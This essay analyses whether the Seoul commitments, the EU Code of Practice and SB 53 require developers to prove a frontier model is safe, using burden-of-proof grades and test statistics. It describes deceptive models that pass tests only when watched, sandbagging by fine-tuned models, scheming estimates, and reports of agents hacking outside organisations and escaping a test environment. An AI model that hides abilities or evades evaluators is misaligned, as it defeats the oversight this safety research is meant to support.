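# Do the Seoul Commitments, the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 make AI developers show that a model is safe before release?

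## Background: company safety frameworks and the three instruments that bear on them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is at or near the limit of what the technology can do at the time. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, so they use the amount of computing power used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the European Union's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of California's.

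Most of the companies that build such models publish a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from them, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. These documents are usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a framework in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

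### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) starts from the sharp disagreement over how dangerous AI is. It argues that someone who wants a moratorium and someone who thinks it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that developers carry on while tests find no dangerous ability, and stop if tests find one that current protections cannot handle. METR said that this works only if the tests are accurate. It saw voluntary promises as a first step that companies could take quickly and as practice for later regulation, and did not expect them to contain the risk.

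Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. Part of its reasoning was that a company has a commercial reason to solve safety problems if it may not train a more powerful model until it has solved the ones that come with that level, and that competitors might follow. Anthropic also likened its policy to pre-market testing of cars and aircraft, in which manufacturers aim to "rigorously demonstrate the safety of a product" before selling it. This is a demanding comparison, because a new type of aircraft must be shown to be safe before an airline can carry passengers on it.

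Governments were involved almost from the start. In the same month, the British Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. They did so on 27 October 2023, days before an international summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", which is another name for the framework idea. Because a government was already involved when companies wrote even the early, voluntary documents, it is harder to tell what any one rule caused.

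### How a framework works

The usual framework goes from a threat to a capability threshold, an evaluation, safeguards and finally a decision. In the standard example, biological weapons, the threat is that someone with modest training uses a model in place of an expert and starts a pandemic.

The developer then describes the level of ability at which this becomes a serious prospect. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR quotes, is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The developer then tests the model's abilities. Anthropic, for example, ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and checked how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Results do not always show clearly whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI reported that some models, before it added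 safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help.

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add protections. It must limit what users can do by training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring its use. It must also keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals. In METR's worked version of the example, a developer that cannot prevent misuse does not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and builds no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

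All of this leaves a lot to judgement, including how much help is "meaningful" and whether a patient attacker could get more out of the model than the testers did. In most cases, the company making these judgements also wrote the threshold and wants to sell the model. The frameworks also differ in how far they go. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine included capability thresholds and seven included commitments to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities. Nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, while those from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

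### The three instruments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The unusually broad group included Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. Four more companies joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary. Each company's main task was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text names no regulator and sets no penalty, so a company that signs and then does nothing risks little beyond its reputation.

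The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the EU AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign can show that they meet the Act by following the Code, while those that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way. Only the chapter on safety and security concerns severe risks, and it applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and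 security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

The Act's rules on these models began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer through an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the delay applies to the separate rules on "high-risk" AI systems, so the enforcement date for these models did not change. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual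 turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office prefers to begin with informal "compliance dialogues". But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it an open question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

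California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of the three that is itself a statute. The legislature passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. An expert report for the governor then emphasized transparency and reporting, and State Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his new bill along those lines, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the main duties, including the duty to publish a framework and follow it, fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings put the number of such companies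 at five to eight. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers.

California's legislature said it passed SB 53 because, although major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, their reporting was too uneven to rely on. The Seoul Commitments and the EU Code build on the same practice. Under all three instruments, the developer writes its own framework, but the instruments differ in what the framework must contain and what happens if the developer ignores it.

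| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| 27 October 2023 | Leading companies publish safety policies at the UK's request |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | Summit in France, the deadline for the Seoul frameworks |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the EU Code |
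| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before August 2025 |

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Whether these frameworks and instruments make a developer show that a model is safe depends on who bears the burden of proof, that is, who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. American product law places that burden on the company for some products and on the regulator for others. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, with trials, that the drug is safe and effective. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has shown that it harms anyone. An electric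 heater needs no such approval. If there are reports of fires and the maker refuses to act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must establish that the heater is a substantial hazard before it can order a recall, so the heater stays on sale if the evidence is inconclusive.

For AI models, the two sides are those who want to release the model and those who want to hold it back, and both are often in the same company. Who bears the burden of proof is also separate from how much proof a rule requires. A rule could put the burden on the developer but require only a weak argument.

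When tests give a clear answer, it hardly matters who has the burden of proof. If a model fails every step of a laboratory protocol, both sides can see that it is no use to a bioterrorist. The burden matters most when a model is suspected of misalignment, which means pursuing aims its developer did not intend and behaving well only while it is being watched. A good test result is then weak evidence of safety, because a deceptive model would produce the same result as a safe one.

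This example, with invented numbers, shows how weak such evidence can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is deceptive in this way. Well-aligned models pass a certain test 99% of the time, and deceptive ones, which are good at recognising tests, pass 90% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is deceptive at (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9%, barely below the original estimate. If it fails, the chance rises to about 53%, which is alarming but not proof. Whatever the result, whoever has the burden of proof will probably be unable to meet it.

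The early documents acknowledged some of this. METR wrote in 2023 that there was no assurance that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Anthropic wrote that its higher safety levels might depend on solving open research problems, such as how to examine a model's internal workings to show that it was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things.

If no available test can show that a model is aligned, requiring the developer to show it amounts to a ban, and a careful company that accepts this duty may fall behind a careless one. METR suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. But if those who want to hold a model back must first prove that it is misaligned, poor tests favour release,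 and the developer has less reason to improve them.

Two questions remain about the three instruments. Do they require a developer to show, before release, that a model's risk is acceptable? And have they changed the companies' frameworks so that the same evidence would now lead to a different decision about release, or have the companies only relabelled their existing rules?

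## How to tell whether a text requires proof of safety

Company frameworks and the rules that apply to them both use the terms "threshold", "evaluation", "safeguard" and "acceptable risk". A clause with these terms may require a developer to hold a model back, or only to publish a paragraph about it. Six questions, asked of each clause separately, can help determine which it requires.

1. What must the developer show?
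2. What happens if the evidence is inconclusive?
3. Must the developer write its reasoning down?
4. Before which step does the duty apply: training, internal use or release?
5. Who judges whether the developer has met it?
6. What follows if the developer fails?

A clause can require a developer to show that it ran certain tests, that the model lacks some ability, or that the risk is acceptable. Only the last is a claim about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that proof that a developer used the best available tests is not yet proof that the system is safe enough. To show that the risk is acceptable, a developer also needs acceptance criteria, which state how low the risk must be to proceed. Some industries use a fixed number. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator go ahead once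 the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Makers of self-driving cars often aim to be at least as safe as a human driver. The same evidence could meet one of these standards and fail another, and if a clause gives no criterion, the developer in effect picks its own.

Courts have rules, often unwritten, about who bears the burden of proof, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). AI developers have no such tradition, so if a clause doesn't assign the burden, whoever decides on the release also decides who bears it, often under commercial pressure.

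The stage at which a text requires proof of safety matters because some dangers arise before release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a developer who finds after training that people could misuse a model can still decide not to deploy it. But training a misaligned model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control, so a duty that applies only right before release comes too late.

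The last two questions are about enforcement. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded OpenAI's framework by what it allows, encourages, requests and demands. They concluded that it demands nothing, partly because the chief executive can reject the advice of the company's own safety group, and partly because the document is only a PDF file. That is a fair assessment of enforcement, but a text can be enforceable without making developers prove that a model is safe. For example, a statute can impose heavy fines on a developer that doesn't publish its test results, and still leave it free to release the model whatever the results are.

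### Four grades

For the burden of proof, the possible answers sort into four grades, here from weakest to strongest, each with an invented clause.

| Grade | Invented clause | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | "The developer shall publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities." | It publishes the results and may release the model |
| Rule-in trigger | "If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer shall add the listed safeguards before release." | It may release the model without the safeguards |
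| Rule-out trigger | "The developer shall add the listed safeguards before release unless tests show that the model is below the threshold." | It must add the safeguards first |
| Full affirmative justification | "The developer shall not release a model until an independent reviewer accepts its written case that the residual risk is below the stated limit." | It may not release the model |

Rule-in wording requires safeguards or a halt only once somebody has shown a danger, while rule-out wording requires them unless somebody has shown that the danger is absent. The original idea behind the frameworks was rule-in, since developers could carry on as long as tests found no dangerous ability. Amazon's framework, as quoted by METR, is also rule-in, because the company applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Some company documents use the phrase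 "rule out", but the phrase alone does not determine their grade.

A rule-out trigger requires much less than full justification. It puts the burden of proof on the developer only for whether the model has the ability in question. A developer who cannot show that the ability is missing adds the listed safeguards and releases the model, and nobody has to show that the safeguards work. Full justification covers the residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are in place.

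One sentence can also set different burdens of proof for different facts. Another invented clause reads: "The developer shall not release a model that has reached the threshold until it has shown that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable." This requires the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't specify who must show whether the model has reached the threshold. If the developer treats an unclear test result as meaning that the model is below the threshold, the safeguards requirement never applies.

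### Thirty trials without a success

A model that reaches a framework's danger threshold can still look harmless in testing. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate on some dangerous laboratory task, and a model fails all 30 of its trials. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. For a model exactly at the threshold, that is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

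Statisticians therefore ask how high p could be before 30 straight failures became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the answer comes from solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The tests are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9.5% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), nearly twice the 5% threshold. Rule-in wording lets the developer release the model without safeguards because nobody has shown that the success rate reaches 5%, while rule-out wording forbids this because nobody has shown that the rate stays below 5%. Bringing the upper bound below the threshold takes 59 trials with no successes, or 93 with one.

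Drug safety uses the same arithmetic. When a feared side effect does not appear among n patients, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this shortcut in the medical literature to 1975, and regulators now expect companies to use it. For 30 trials it gives 10%, close to the exact figure. The usual textbook interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails here because it infers uncertainty from the variation in the results. Thirty identical failures have no variation, so a developer could report a success rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that such intervals are unreliable on small tests in general.

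The bound also depends on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact expression over the 3/n shortcut because the exact expression works at any level. At 99% confidence, 30 failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 14%, and the developer needs 90 failures to get below 5%. A rule-out clause that gives a threshold but no confidence level is therefore incomplete.

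Rule-in wording has a similar problem. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is above 5%, testers need at least five successes in 30 trials. Zero to four successes can't show whether the rate is above or below 5%. On a strict reading, a rule-in clause would therefore allow the release of a model that had succeeded four times, an observed rate of 13%. A more cautious developer would treat any observed rate above 5% as exceeding the threshold, which takes only two successes. Few readers would notice which of these standards a clause used.

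Rule-out wording has drawbacks too. A model with a true success rate of 1%, far below the threshold, has only a 55% chance of failing 59 times in a row, so nearly half of such models would get safeguards they did not need unless the developer ran more trials. Extra trials are easy to run if a computer grades the answers, but difficult if each one takes a volunteer a week in a laboratory.

Danger is harder to prove when the harm is rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied exact bounds of this kind to harmful outputs. When sampling found no harmful output, the lower bound on the rate stayed at zero, and raising that bound above zero takes an enormous number of samples if the true rate is small. A rule-in clause might therefore never apply to a model that does something terrible once in every million conversations, even if people have many millions of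 conversations with it.

All of this assumes that the trials measure what the model can do, when they measure only what it did for these testers, with these prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of under-elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out an ability that a model has. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when it could try repeatedly. A confidence interval around the original 5% would not have revealed this, because it covers only chance variation within one set-up. Reviewers of drug trials have a similar problem. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly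 the investigators looked as well as how many patients they studied.

More trials do not help either against a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose, since it can fail 59 times as easily as 30. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), built models that do something close to this by fine-tuning them to imitate the abilities of a weaker model. Further training on examples of the task can reveal some hidden abilities, but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, only where people can supply the examples. It does not work for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

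So even 59 failures meet a rule-out clause only if the clause doesn't take into account how hard the testers tried. A stricter clause would require the developer to show that its testers were at least as good as the attackers it is concerned about, and that the model was not performing below its ability. The developer would have to argue for both claims, since no single test result can settle them.

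### Safety cases

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, it spread after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s raised doubts about the older approach, which required companies only to follow design rules and gave them little reason to examine their own systems as a whole. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

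Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and the developer must prepare a new case once improvements use up that margin. They say that showing a model is below every threshold in the company's framework is not enough for a safety case, because the developer must also explain why models below those thresholds are safe.

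Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it.
- Control: it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: other AI systems, which have earned trust, judge it safe.

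Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. Under their account of the inability argument, 30 failed trials establish little on their own. The developer must also argue that its red team, the people who play the attackers, has found the strategies that matter, and that a model which fails the test tasks could not carry out those strategies. It has to show that the model fails even after training on the tasks, and that such training reliably brings out what the model can do. It also has to argue that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is a match for real attackers. None of the sixteen concrete arguments they rated got full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

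Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that a regulator name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that the developer show that it stays below those limits. They base this on nuclear power, where the designers of an American reactor must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Their illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. Repeated trials could not establish such a figure, because the 3/n shortcut would require about 300,000 uneventful runs of a situation that nobody can stage even once. They therefore want evidence from the model's internal workings, its training and the company's security practices as well as from its behaviour.

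Later work has mostly added demands. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that whoever decides on deployment needs to know how much confidence the safety claim deserves and where the main doubts lie. Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, think that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, they write, and testing is only one step in showing this. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and to argue that it is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. On this view, even a strict duty to justify a release would come too late in the model's development.

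### Two objections

One objection is that a safety case turns its writers into advocates for their own product. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects the exercise to harm researchers' judgement because it asks them to argue that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence about whether it is. Clymer and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem and suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They accept that a safety case can become a rubber stamp, which engineers call "paper safety", and propose to prevent this by gathering evidence about hazards from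 the start of development. Clymer's own experience counts against Greenblatt's fear, because thinking about safety cases made him take seriously the failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The objection is strongest where the company that writes the case also decides whether to accept it. It is weaker if a different team, or preferably a different organisation, can reject the case and has the expertise to judge it. Governments are still building that expertise.

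The harder objection is that no accepted method can show that a capable model is aligned. Barnett and Thiergart write that researchers lack even a theoretical way to measure what a model is inclined to do. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is missing. He treats a 0.25% existential risk as tolerable. If all the evidence about a very powerful model were favourable, which he thinks about 15% likely, he might still put the chance that it was scheming against its developers at 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence that favoured safety by about 13 to 1. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of managing this if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, and he does not expect them to stop if they fail.

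Buhl and colleagues answer that this is no reason to give up safety cases, because if nobody can make an adequate case for a sufficiently dangerous system, nobody should deploy it. But because some rivals are careless, Greenblatt thinks a more responsible company often should not stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar position. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but does not commit Anthropic to doing so alone.

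Another reply avoids the need to prove alignment. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, Mikita Balesni and colleagues assume that the model is misaligned and argue only that it could not do serious harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses this approach as suitably conservative. The argument works while models are weak or their surroundings are secure, but less well as models become more capable. For now, Clymer and Greenblatt both favour a risk report, in which the company sets out the dangers it sees without having to persuade anyone that the model is safe. Such a report may well be more honest. But a text that requires one imposes a duty to disclose, not a burden of proof, unless it ties a release decision to what the report contains.

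### Substantive change, relabelling and common misreadings

The same approach works for comparing two versions of a framework. A reader can compare what each version would have the developer do given the same evidence. The change is substantive if the versions lead to different decisions about whether to release the model or which safeguards must come with release, and otherwise it is only relabelling.

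A reader needs to try more than one set of evidence, because rule-in and rule-out wording can give the same answer. Both require safeguards for a model that succeeds in 20 of 30 trials, and neither requires them for one that fails 200 in a row under testing that everyone accepts as thorough. They differ on a model that fails all 30 trials. Suppose a company replaces "if tests show that a model has reached the threshold" with "where a documented capability determination establishes Tier 2 status". The new phrase sounds more rigorous, but the model with 30 failures can still be released without safeguards. Changing "if tests show that it has" to "unless tests show that it has not" looks like a minor edit, but it holds that model back until it has safeguards. A substantive change can also loosen a rule. If the company raises its threshold from 5% to 20%, a model with five successes in 30 trials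 no longer needs safeguards.

Some changes fit this test badly. A new duty to test more thoroughly, or to publish the results, doesn't change the decision that given evidence leads to, but it may change what evidence exists or who can object to it. Such a duty is not substantive by the definition used here, but it deserves a separate note. A new reviewer with the power to refuse release may decide unclear cases differently under the same criteria. That counts as a substantive change, although its size will only become clear in practice.

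A duty to justify a release, such as the one in Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, could be a duty to put forward some evidence or a duty to convince. Some legal systems distinguish these as the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. The most common misreading is to treat the word "justify" as a standard. The duty is a burden of persuasion only if a developer could write its justification in good faith and still fail. If the text sets no criterion and nobody can reject the document, a page of weak reasons is enough to comply.

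Words such as "shall" and "must" can also mislead. They show that a duty is binding, but a binding duty can still have a rule-in trigger. Unclear tests never trigger a promise to halt development if it applies only when tests have shown a danger that safeguards cannot handle, even though such a promise sounds stricter than any other. Safety margins can mislead as well. A company that lowers its alarm threshold from a 5% success rate to 2% will act earlier on a model that is visibly improving. Under rule-in wording, the lower threshold makes no difference for the model that failed all 30 trials, because nobody has shown that the model reaches 2% either.

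## What the Seoul commitments ask, and who delivered

The Seoul commitments consist of an opening pledge, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the opening, the companies promise to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". The word "demonstrate" appears nowhere else in the text that AGORA reproduces. The promise to demonstrate concerns a company's general approach, so a company can keep it without showing anything about a particular model.

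### The eight paragraphs

Paragraph I covers risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle". Companies must assess a model before they deploy it, but before and during training only "as appropriate", so each company decides whether to look for dangers that arise before release. Companies should also consider how well their safeguards work and, where appropriate, what independent evaluators and governments have found.

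Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and check whether a model has breached a threshold or is getting close. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have some input, but the company chooses the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government, but the companies' deadline did not depend on that work.

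The definitions let a company express its thresholds as model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. This choice affects what the commitments require. If the threshold is a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, good safeguards can bring a dangerous model back below it. But if the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, a filter on the model's answers doesn't remove that ability, so the company needs a second standard for how good the filter must be. The only standard in the text is the word "adequately". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that companies were increasingly choosing capability thresholds, and that it was unclear whether these kept risk to an acceptable level.

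Paragraph III requires companies to describe how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. Paragraph IV contains the pledge to hold back a model. Under paragraphs V and VI, companies keep improving their methods, keep their promises, and assign people and money to doing so. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models and check whether they follow their frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

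### When a company cannot tell whether a model is over the threshold

Paragraph IV covers the processes companies will follow if a model "poses risks that meet or exceed the pre-defined thresholds". These include continuing "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme case, companies promise "not to develop or deploy" the model if no safeguards can bring its risks under the thresholds.

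The Seoul commitments don't cover what a company should do when it doesn't know whether its model has reached a threshold. For example, the model in the previous section failed all 30 trials but could still be above the 5% threshold.

On a rule-in reading, the company may release this model without further safeguards. The processes in paragraph IV start only if the model poses risks at or above the threshold, and nobody has found that it does. The pledge not to deploy has a similar gap. It applies when safeguards *cannot* keep the risk below the threshold, and a company that is unsure whether its safeguards can do this has not established that they can't.

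On a rule-out reading, "only if they assess" means that before every release the company must conclude that the risk will stay below the threshold. Thirty failed trials don't support that conclusion, so the company would have to run more trials, add safeguards or wait.

The grammar favours the rule-in reading, since "only if" appears in a description of what happens once a model has met a threshold. The text's purpose supports the rule-out reading, as does the promise in paragraph V to ensure that risks "remain below" the thresholds, which is hard for companies to do without knowing where the risks are. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, took a position in between. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, he welcomed the promise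 to halt models "where they present extreme risks until they can make them safe". On this account, someone has to find the danger first, and the company then has to show that its safeguards are good enough. This reading probably fits the wording best, and it would allow the release of the model with 30 failures.

Even the rule-out reading is weaker than it looks, because the company makes the assessment and the text specifies no confidence level. A company could see zero successes in 30 trials, conclude in good faith that the rate is below 5%, and release the model.

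The Seoul commitments require a company to put its framework in writing, but not its reasons for considering a particular model safe enough to release. The company is also supposed to publicly disclose each model's capabilities and limitations. Nobody outside the company has the power to reject its thresholds or conclusions, and the text attaches no consequence to breaking a promise. On the burden of proof, the commitments therefore amount to a rule-in trigger on the more natural reading and a rule-out trigger on the stricter one, but neither reading requires a full affirmative justification.

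The opening also allows companies to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" over time, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. The pledge not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise even that pledge on those terms.

### Who published a framework

The sixteen original signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Four more companies signed later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American start-up Magic, and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

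The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies shortly after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge, and it gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, breaks the results down into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. The grades are one group's opinion of the documents' quality, and Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework.

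xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It gave itself until 10 May to finish the document and missed that date too, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). A fuller version followed in August 2025, a month after xAI had released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March of that year, including xAI's draft. In December it counted the same twelve companies, some of which had since revised their documents. Eight signatories were missing from both counts. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM as having only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung as having published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing comparable.

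Publishing a framework is also only part of the promise. A company that follows the Seoul text closely would have thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development, since the pledge covers both. METR recorded which frameworks contained each of these elements, and putting its lists together gives this result:

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
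| Framework with capability thresholds and both halting conditions | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework without at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

So six of the twenty signatories had written frameworks with all three elements. This count is slightly strict, because the Seoul text allows thresholds that don't refer to capabilities. But it is also lenient, because METR recorded whether a framework contained a halting condition without judging the condition's quality.

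*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in each of the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising against the standards of much older industries, but the companies also fell well short of the best of what AI companies had already written. A framework that took the best existing version of every element would have scored 54%.

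The Seoul text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached, and that every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. With wording like this, an outsider often can't tell what a company would do, or whether it has done what it promised.

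An outside audit would be of limited help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if reviewers assess a company against its promises as written, compliance may be hard to measure and the result highly open to interpretation. One alternative it describes is for the company to turn its promises into specific controls before the review. That would make the review easier, but the company or a firm it hires would then decide what the promises mean.

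The most recent count, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and includes nine developers, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had not, sixteen months after the deadline.

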